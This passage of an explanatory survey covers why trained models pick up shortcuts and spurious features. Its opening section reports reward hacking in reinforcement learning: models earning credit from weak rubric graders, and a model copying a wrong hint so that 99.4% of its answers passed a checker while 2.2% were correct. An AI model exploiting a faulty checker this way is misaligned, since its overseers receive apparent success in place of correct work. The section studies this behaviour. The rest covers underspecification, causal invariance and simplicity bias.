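For open-ended questions, the checker is often a language model that grades answers against a list of criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the grader's mistakes from faults in the criteria. They trained a model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models grade the same answers. Among the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit at each checkpoint, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical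 questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader in training, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

Part of that rise could have come from real improvements becoming scarcer as training went on. But the medical model's score on a separate test, HealthBench, also peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain, so its answers did get worse.

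The stronger grader did not solve the whole problem, because even a grader that applied these criteria perfectly would have rewarded the wrong thing. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who did not preferred the original. The trained model's answers improved mostly in completeness and became less factually correct and less concise.

### Does training create the exploitation or inherit it?

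The formula for sycophancy gives a reason to expect inheritance when a checker only passes or fails each answer. A wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, 1, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, e^β. Both answers become more common, but their ratio stays the same as in the original model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this result as a baseline and lists some studies that agree with it and others in which training amplified the errors.

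Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that the persistent errors the reward missed were mostly present before training. The study trained a small programming model on 250 tasks in two ways, one rewarding programs that passed the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred extra tests per task. Over 400 steps with the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the untrained models already produced the same wrong output at least as often among the programs that passed.

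The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart. Two other small models also showed no growth, including in runs of 800 steps. The extra tests had faults too, and a detailed audit found that only about 48% of the programs flagged as errors in the main experiment were definitely wrong. The results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, so larger models or longer training could still show growth.

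Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, found that reinforcement learning strongly amplified a shortcut favored by the reward. Their model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always passed. After reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

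If p is the share of answers that the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

share of correct answers = p(1 − q)

Training raises p, but correctness falls if q grows fast enough to outweigh that gain. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

A training record that contains only the checker's verdicts cannot show whether the accepted answers are correct. The rewards, updates and logs would be the same if every accepted answer were correct or if half of them were wrong, so telling the two cases apart requires independent information about correctness.

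The digit experiment shows that training can amplify the behavior, but not that it can create it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained the model on demonstrations, 30% of which were wrong answers that would pass the checker. They cite work by Lukas Helff and colleagues as a case where training seems to elicit such behavior. In that work, models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples, but they often just listed each example's label, which was all the checker tested.

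Li and colleagues produced both outcomes in one small experiment. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each. This kept the number of errors in the checker constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer made up about 13% of the network's accepted answers, averaged over the problems. After training, that share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one. The 16% figure varied widely between runs, but the share rose by 66 percentage points with a standard method that learns from sampled answers.

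This happens because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. When it is rewarded for a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer more likely on other problems too. Updates from problems where the answer fails make it less likely, but a wrong answer that passes on every problem has no such updates to offset the increase. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer mattered.

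This could reconcile the larger studies. A faulty program in Zhang's experiment passes the tests for one task, whereas copying the hint in the digit experiment works on every prompt. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on full-size language models. In their experiment, the network also gave more of the accepted wrong answers with the two largest training step sizes, even when each answer was accepted on only one problem.

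## When can training data not separate a cause from a correlate?

Training data can fail to favor the core feature even without a faulty reward. The core and spurious features may agree in every example, as in the original CoinRun levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The task is then underspecified, because nothing in the data favors one feature over the other. Or the features may disagree in some examples, with the spurious one right more often, so that the most accurate predictor on the training data uses the spurious feature.

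A system has to lose some training accuracy to be robust in a conflict, but not in an underspecified task, where the robust rule already fits the training data as well as any other.

### Rules that fit equally well

In genetics, many variants occur together so regularly that it is hard to tell which of them affect the body. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built 1,000 predictors of the pressure inside a person's eye, each using a different selection of variants from the same clusters of near-duplicates. The predictors did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor that did best on British people would have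 helped little in finding one that did well on the others.

The paper's epidemic example shows the ambiguity in a model with just two unknowns. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. With invented numbers, a ten-day illness with β = 0.3 and a two-day illness with β = 0.7 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Under the standard equations, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak of the ten-day illness, compared with about 5% for the two-day one. Halving the transmission rate would make the two-day illness die out but only slow the ten-day one.

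D'Amour and colleagues tested whether neural networks have the same problem by training copies of a network that differed only in the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values, among other things. If the data favor a particular shortcut, every copy should learn it, but if they don't favor any one rule, the copies may behave differently on stress tests, whose inputs are designed to reveal which rule a model follows.

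In one experiment, researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 separate times to work out whom a pronoun refers to, producing 100 models. All 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The stress test used sentences that mention one person by profession and another person, with wording that settles which of them the pronoun refers to. A model could instead go by stereotype and assume, for example, that "she" is the nurse. For each profession, the researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed each model's answers, then correlated those changes with the share of the profession's workers who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, and a model's score on the standard test barely predicted it.

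This correlation measures how closely a model's leanings follow the employment figures, not how strong those leanings are. The lowest value was still well above zero, so all 100 models had apparently learned the stereotype to some degree. Underspecification explains why the seed affected how closely each model followed the stereotype, but it doesn't explain why they all leaned the same way, which was due to something in the data or the training method.

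Results for images were similar. Fifty copies of ResNet50 averaged 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, their average fell to 19.7% and their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Changing the random seed may reveal only a few of the rules that fit the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) searched for more by training several models together and penalizing them if their outputs responded to the same changes in an image. On a set of questions about photographs, three models gave the same answers to most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the picture. This shows that different rules can fit the same data, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

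### When the shortcut is more accurate

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a task in which two features, digit shape and color, conflict. A network must separate low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9) in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a network that read every digit perfectly would be right only 75% of the time. They then colored each digit red or green so that color usually matched the final label in training but not at test. The training data came from two environments, or data sources, each with its own correlations.

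| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color matches the label | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit shape matches the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With equal numbers of examples from both training environments, a rule based only on color is correct on (80 + 90) / 2 = 85% of examples in training and 10% at test. A rule based on shape is correct on 75% in every environment.

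Combining the two features doesn't improve training accuracy. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, and since the researchers introduced the two kinds of error independently, the probabilities are

P(color right, shape wrong) = 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21

P(color wrong, shape right) = 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 0.11

The most accurate rule therefore follows color whenever color and shape disagree. More data from the same two environments would not change this. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the standard way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. It presumably exceeded the 85% training accuracy of color alone by memorizing some examples. A network that saw the digits only in gray scored 73.0% at test, so the shapes could be learned.

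Comparing the environments reveals what the pooled data do not. Color matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. A learner that keeps the environments separate can therefore identify color as the unstable feature before it sees any test data. Arjovsky and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let Φ(X) be the features that a network extracts from an input X. They are invariant if, for any value h that occurs in both environments e and e′,

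E[Y | Φ(X) = h] in e = E[Y | Φ(X) = h] in e′

For given feature values, the expected label should be the same in every environment. Shape meets this condition, but color does not. Arjovsky and colleagues based a training method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), on this condition. IRM has had mixed results on realistic data.

The comparison works only if the spurious correlation varies between environments. If color matched 85% of the labels in both environments, it would look as stable as shape and be more accurate. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, because the correlation will be about the same in each part. A feature that is stable in two environments may also fail in a third. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training extends to new environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough, but the number required grows with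 the number of input features. They have no such proof for neural networks, although two environments were enough in their experiment.

In Colored MNIST, color predicts the training labels better than shape does only because some labels were flipped. With correct labels, shape would predict every one. D'Amour and colleagues argue that in many perception tasks, the relevant features also determine the label with high certainty. In Waterbirds, for instance, a network that recognized the birds would be more accurate in training than one that relied on the background, though only because of the 240 mismatched images. What a network learns from so few exceptions depends on which rules training tends to produce.

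In practice, the most accurate predictor on the training data sometimes relies on a correlate. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may know things about the patient that the image doesn't show, so the marks can add information, and the most accurate predictor on those images would use them. But it would fail on images of lesions that nobody has marked yet.

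### The causal hierarchy theorem

No amount of data from a single Colored MNIST environment could show that color was unstable. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, proves a theorem about Pearl's three levels that puts a general limit on what observation can reveal. The theorem concerns structural causal models, in which an equation gives each variable's value from its direct causes and random noise.

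According to the theorem, for almost every such model M there is another model M′ that produces exactly the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about an intervention:

P_M(v) = P_M′(v) for every observation v, but

P_M(y | do(x)) ≠ P_M′(y | do(x)) for some x and y

Similarly, for almost every causal model, even the results of every possible experiment leave some counterfactual question open. In the formal statement in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), "almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero. Roughly, a model drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being an exception.

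In the invented example of two hospitals and their metal tokens, pneumonia appeared in 37% of scans with the token on the left and 13% of those with it on the right. Suppose the records list only the token's position and the diagnosis. In one model, the hospital influences both. In a rival model, the token itself causes pneumonia at those same rates. Both models fit the records perfectly, however many scans there are. But if technicians put every token on the left, the hospital model predicts a pneumonia rate of 25% and the token model predicts 37%. We know that tokens don't cause pneumonia only from information outside these records.

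*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much causal information can be missing from observational data, even when the data is infinite. It constructs a family of systems in which a fixed-length description can answer every observational question, but answering the interventional ones takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the system's size.

The theorem shows that observational data leave at least one interventional question open, but they may still answer others. For a cow classifier, the relevant question is whether its labels would stay correct if the background or something else in the scene changed. The theorem also doesn't apply to data that include interventions, such as experimental results. Data from separate environments can provide similar information if the environments differ because one part of the system changed, such as the reliability of color in Colored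 MNIST.

The theorem also does not rule out drawing causal conclusions from observation combined with assumptions. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention one well-known case. If all relationships are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes, observational data are enough to recover the whole model. However, their version of the theorem implies that assumptions strong enough to support causal inference in general cannot be verified statistically and have to come from other knowledge, such as what a doctor knows about lungs.

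### Do causal features transfer better?

If causal relationships stay the same while other correlations change, a predictor that uses only the causes of an outcome should work better in new populations. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this idea on 16 tasks with real tabular data, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or will vote. Each dataset covered several populations (racial groups, in the diabetes task).

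They sorted the features using medical and social research. Of the 25 features for diabetes, they classed only four as clearly causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features included obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from treating it. Six others, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

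In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate on both familiar and new populations, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models limited to clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. Nastl and Hardt also measured how far accuracy dropped in new populations, since a less accurate model might still be more stable. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. Using causal features led to a smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the most common answer. In the five tasks that included likely effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new populations. Methods designed to find invariant relationships, including IRM, did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

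Nastl and Hardt don't claim to have refuted the theory. The theory says that a predictor f using all the direct causes achieves the smallest possible worst-case error,

min_f max_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f(X))]

where Q ranges over the distributions that interventions on the features can produce. This requires that the data include every direct cause and that the process producing the outcome stay the same. Even then, another predictor can do better when the shift is mild. The study is evidence that common tabular datasets don't meet these conditions.

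It is weaker evidence against relying on core features, because some core features are effects, like the shadow on the lung, and a predictor limited to causes has to ignore them. A cause's relationship with the outcome can also change from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of small classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

### Explaining the result

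In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) respond to Nastl and Hardt by examining the three datasets where using all features had the largest advantage. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal, such as birthplace and race in the income task, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between populations. For many of the other features, this relationship hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders.

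They also ran a simulation in which the outcome was

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

with x as the causal feature and r as a set of other features. With s = 1 in both training and testing, using all the features worked better. When s changed to −1 at test, using only x worked better. This adds little evidence, because the researchers chose which relationship to reverse. The equation also makes r an influence on y, so the simulation really shows the cost of relying on an unstable feature, whether or not it is a cause.

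Their reading of the real data is more convincing, but it also supports Nastl and Hardt's practical point. The theoretical stability of causal mechanisms is of limited use if researchers who consult the scientific literature can't reliably select stable features.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) develops the explanation based on confounding. If an unmeasured factor U influences both the features and the outcome Y, and U varies between populations, then the relationship between the causal features and Y also varies. In the paper's simulation, Y rose with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave the opposite trend. Adding a feature that carried information about U improved predictions in new environments, even though that feature did not cause Y.

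A stand-in like this helps in a new population only if its relationship to the hidden factor stays the same. The X-ray token's relationship to the hospital does not stay the same. In many of the 16 tasks, such relationships may have been stable enough for the stand-ins to help.

Some newer evidence favors using causal information as a guide rather than a filter. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that uses an approximate causal graph this way when it constructs new features for tabular data. When the researchers trained it on census data from California and tested it on Texas and Ohio, or trained it on 2014 and tested it on 2018, it kept 91 to 95% of its original performance. A competing program that relied on correlations did worse than the unprocessed features in two of the three tests. Causal information seems to help on this real dataset, but the researchers tested ways to construct features,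 so the result doesn't show that discarding non-causal ones would work.

Whether to keep a spurious feature can also depend on a change that can't be detected from the inputs. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates a feature X that tracks a cause missing from the inputs. Keeping X gives better predictions when the missing cause shifts, but dropping it is better when X itself shifts a lot. Some pairs of shifts produce the same distribution of inputs, so no method can distinguish them from the inputs alone. The paper's method chooses features based on the inputs, and its error was between that of always keeping X and that of always dropping it.

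A few labeled examples from the new population can help settle the matter. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate how many a linear model needs. Suppose that partial causal knowledge has narrowed the choice to k sets of features, and that the original population supplied plenty of data for training a predictor on each. With n labeled examples from the new population, a learner can reliably benefit from the best set if its error there is lower than the others' by a margin Δ of roughly

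Δ ≥ log(k) / n

up to a constant factor. With much smaller margins, no algorithm can reliably do so. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the new population differs greatly from the old one. When the populations are similar, the candidate predictors may perform too much alike for a small sample to show which is best.

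## Why does training favor the easier feature?

Standard training often produces a network that relies on a shortcut even when a better feature is available, as with the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Researchers call this tendency to use easier-to-learn features "simplicity bias". Gradient descent, the usual training method, explains much of it. Each step changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The features that lower the loss fastest at the start may not be the most reliable, and learning them changes what the network learns afterward.

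### How an easy feature weakens the pressure to learn another

Suppose that a network sorts inputs into two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, by giving each input x a score f(x). The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the network is right, and large when it is right and confident. The usual loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's influence on the next training step is proportional to

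1 / (1 + e^m)

This equals 0.5 when the margin is 0, about 0.05 when it is 3, and about 0.002 when it is 6. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have almost no effect on further training.

In an invented example, the background matches the bird in 95 of 100 images. Each image starts with an influence of 0.5, so the matching images total 47.5 and the five exceptions total 2.5. The network soon learns the background. When its margin reaches 3 on the matching images and −3 on the exceptions, the totals are 4.5 and 4.8. Most of the remaining pressure to learn about birds then comes from the five exceptions, and the network can reduce it by memorizing them. Without exceptions, almost no pressure would remain.

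Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed the first part of this process in a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they showed the network only the background or only the bird from pictures of landbirds on land. Its scores for the backgrounds settled much sooner than its scores for the birds. For a simplified model of very wide networks, they prove that the spurious feature dominates early training if

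β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. The factor is 2α − 1 because the exceptions push in the opposite direction and cancel part of the majority's effect. With α at 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird.

The later part of the process is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a general theory and illustrated it with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers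 then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, and the network now used only the horizontal position. Longer training, several kinds of regularization and a different optimizer did not change this.

In the formal definition, z_j* is how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature j, and s_i is the strength of feature i in the data. Feature i starves feature j if

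dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

When two features of unequal strength occur together in the same examples, making one stronger reduces the network's use of the other, even though the other is unchanged. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two-class classification with networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models during training.

In one thought experiment, a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to read the arrows. Once it can read the arrows, its loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it chess, even though the book contains the information it would need.

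If this account is right, a network that cannot become so confident should learn more of the weaker features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on large scores. On CelebA, the hair-color task, worst-group accuracy rose from 40% to 83% with the same images. This supports the account, although the researchers also tuned four settings for the task. They note that starvation can also be useful, since ignoring weak features may prevent overfitting when the strong feature remains reliable.

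### Networks that ignore a perfect feature

Simplicity bias can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. They measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to make the best use of the feature. One straight cut is enough if all high values belong to one class and all low values to the other, while classes that alternate in five bands require four cuts.

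In one dataset, the top half of every image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. To find out which half a trained network used, the researchers shuffled each half in turn among the images. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles changed neither the network's accuracy nor its confidence. All four architectures gave this result, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

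Even when synthetic data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, the networks used only the simple one.

Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy on new data. Networks trained with it reached about 95%, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was 98% to nearly 100%, so they had apparently memorized most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong.

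These experiments show that a network can neglect a feature it is able to learn. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are simple, but the experiments don't test this, because a digit is as legitimate a basis for the label as a truck. The datasets are also artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used partly synthetic data because no general definition of a "feature" applied to ordinary photographs.

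### Why gradient descent tends toward a large margin

Another explanation concerns where training ends up. A linear classifier scores an input by a weighted sum, w·x. If it can separate two classes perfectly, many different weight vectors w will do so, and scaling up any of them brings the loss closer to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent nevertheless tends toward one particular direction, given by

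minimize ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example

The solution is known as the max-margin classifier. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

This again happens because confident examples lose influence. For large margins, an example's influence is about e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the influence of one with a margin of 10. These ratios become more extreme as the weights grow, until nearly all the influence comes from the examples closest to the boundary. Each step then moves the boundary away from those examples. This is often desirable, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the result to explain why trained classifiers do well on new data from the same source.

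Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier very slowly. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, and log t is only about 14 after a million steps, so real training may stop well short of that classifier. The result is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that other optimizers, such as the widely used Adam, lead to different solutions.

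### Why a large margin favors large features

The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1, so it favors features with large values. A feature that takes the values 10 and −10 needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to ‖w‖². A feature that takes the values 1 and −1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that training can favor a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In their data, the core feature always equaled the label, 1 or −1. The shortcut was ten times as large but matched the label in only 90% of training examples. The other 298 features were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was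 100% in training but less than 40% in the test, although using the core feature alone would have given 100% in both.

The model also had to classify the exceptions correctly, which it did using the noise. In an invented case, suppose 10 of 100 training examples are exceptions and each example has 1,000 noise features. Let the weights on the noise be γ times the sum of the exceptions' own noise, with each exception's noise multiplied by its label. Every exception's margin then rises by about 1,000γ, because its own noise is part of the sum. The other examples' noise is unrelated to the sum, so their margins typically shift by only about 100γ, up or down. A classifier can therefore use the shortcut for most examples and memorize the rest. If the shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, this combination needs a ‖w‖² of only about 0.3, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

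Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise features. The classifier memorizes the noise in the training exceptions, but new exceptions have different noise, so its accuracy on them is no better than chance. Researchers had often attributed shortcut learning to having more parameters than training examples, but this model had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples.

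The core feature would give every example the same margin, while a shortcut gives the examples it fits a different margin from the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that in their task, any classifier with equal margins on all training examples must use only the core feature, and they base a training method on this result.

### What happens when every direction has the same variance

If large features have an unfair advantage, putting all features on the same scale should reduce reliance on shortcuts. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Their probes were linear classifiers that read the internal activity of a trained network. The researchers first broke this activity down into uncorrelated directions and measured how much the data vary along each. If λ_k is the variance along direction k and v_k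 is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling to unit variance, the quantity that the max-margin classifier minimizes is

‖w‖² = Σ v_k² / λ_k

The division by λ_k favors directions with high variance. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the data so that every direction has a variance of 1. It requires no labels for the spurious feature and leaves the information in the data essentially unchanged.

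On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a probe on a ResNet50 by 13.5 percentage points. This accuracy was 23.6 points higher with whitening than with standardization, which rescales each measured feature separately but leaves the correlations between them. Whitening also significantly improved the results on CelebA. On MNLI, the inference dataset, where the spurious cue was a negation word such as "never", whitening made no significant difference.

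Holstege and colleagues also measured how much each classifier relied on high-variance directions. On all three datasets, including MNLI, whitening reduced this reliance, so the variance bias was present in each case. But removing it helped only where the high-variance directions apparently carried the spurious feature. The researchers suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a model may need them to judge some sentences correctly.

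Their theorem covers synthetic data much like those of Puli and colleagues, with more noise features than training examples. Suppose the shortcut matches the label in 90% of training examples, and the core feature and the shortcut each include noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before scaling. After whitening, the core feature gets a weight of about 0.97, and the shortcut contributes about 0.02 to the score, however large its scale.

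This is good evidence for the margin explanation in linear classifiers, because whitening removes the proposed cause and changes little else. The explanation is harder to apply to a whole network. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a boundary using all the features would have had a much larger margin than the one the networks learned. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that such theories describe the margin in a network's internal representation, which can be large even when the margin in the original input is small. In a deep network, training also determines which features become large internally, so the early stages still matter.

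### Predictivity and availability

A feature may dominate because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish the first property, predictivity, from the second, availability. They define predictivity as the probability that the feature alone gives the right label. They point out that a feature's "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation combines both properties.

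Their synthetic data had two underlying features, one core and one shortcut, and they converted each into 100 numbers. They changed a feature's predictivity by moving the two classes closer together or farther apart. They changed its availability either by multiplying its numbers by a constant or by passing them through layers of a random network, which made the feature harder to recover.

Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have made some use of the shortcut. The researchers therefore defined

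shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the ideal classifier's reliance on it

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on the one with greater availability. When the shortcut was much more available, they relied on it even if it was less predictive. For example, the bias was present when the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and had a predictivity of 85%. The bias increased with the number of layers.

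Linear models showed little bias. Adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, was enough to produce it. This seems to conflict with the results of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model strongly favored a large feature. The difference probably comes from the data. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the classes overlapped and there was no noise to memorize, so no linear classifier could separate them perfectly. In that case, multiplying a feature by ten divides its best weight by ten, and the predictions stay the same. Scale affects a linear model when the classes are separable or when a penalty keeps the weights small.

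Hermann and colleagues also analyzed very wide networks with one hidden layer. They prove that availability has no effect on which feature a linear network is more sensitive to. In a ReLU network, the more available shortcut has the greater effect when

a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c

where a is a feature's scale and μ increases with its predictivity. For a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% and a core feature with 90%, the shortcut needs to be only about 24% larger. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the effect but says little about its size.

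The researchers found the same pattern in pictures that each contained a circle and a square, whose colors carried the two features. A ResNet18 relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the shortcut shape was four times as large as the other, the bias persisted even if the shortcut shape was less predictive. This may help explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts, since they often fill most of a photograph. On Waterbirds images, making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or taking away the background's color all improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

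### A theorem about XOR

These theories mostly concern linear models or networks so wide that they behave like linear models. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed a small nonlinear network throughout training. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and its hidden and output layers learn at the same time by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a batch of examples.

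The task is XOR ("exclusive or"). Each example is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label depends only on whether the first two numbers differ. The third number usually equals the label, and the rest are noise.

| First number | Second number | Label | Third number in most examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first two numbers are predictive only together, so the core feature is nonlinear. The third number is a linear shortcut that fails in a share λ of the examples, the minority group.

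Learning goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the third number takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so every unit pushes the prediction toward the shortcut.

In the second phase, the shortcut grows exponentially. If η is the step size and θ is the initial size of the weights, the changes per step are approximately

shortcut weight: η (current size + θ)

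XOR weight: at most η (current size + θ/√d)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Both grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut has a large head start. With 10,000 inputs, the extra term is 100 times as large for the shortcut. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions almost always equal the third number.

The third phase takes up most of training. The network confidently classifies the majority correctly and the minority incorrectly, with average margins of about γ and −γ. The shortcut grows more slowly, but the growth of the XOR weights shrinks by a factor of about e^(−γ), because the majority examples have stopped contributing to the gradient. The same loss of influence causes gradient starvation.

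The theorem states that at the end of training, for some constant C,

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C) and minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

As d grows, these approach 1 and 0. The network trains on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The proof assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share must shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. This is a strong assumption, since the share in Waterbirds is a fixed 5%, but only the third phase requires it. With a fixed λ, the shortcut stops growing when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for a minority of 10%. The suppression then stops getting stronger, and the minority examples continue to favor XOR.

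LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network can then learn the core feature. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several hidden units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It did not lose the shortcut, which remained in a separate set of units. In an idealized calculation for a single unit, the XOR weight grows at the rate

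R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 for a minority of 10% and 0.09 for 1%, so rare exceptions make learning the core feature several times slower.

The network in this theorem sees new examples at every step, so it cannot memorize the exceptions. But a network that trains repeatedly on the same 56 pictures of waterbirds on land could memorize them, which could remove the remaining pressure to recognize the birds before the network learns to do so. The result for a fixed minority may therefore be too optimistic about ordinary training.

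### Changing the optimizer

If the order of learning causes the problem, an optimizer that makes the network learn features more evenly might avoid it. Muon is a recent optimizer that developers have used to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4. At each step, gradient descent calculates a matrix of changes to a layer's weights, in which some directions are much stronger than others. Muon adjusts this matrix so that all its directions have about the same strength.

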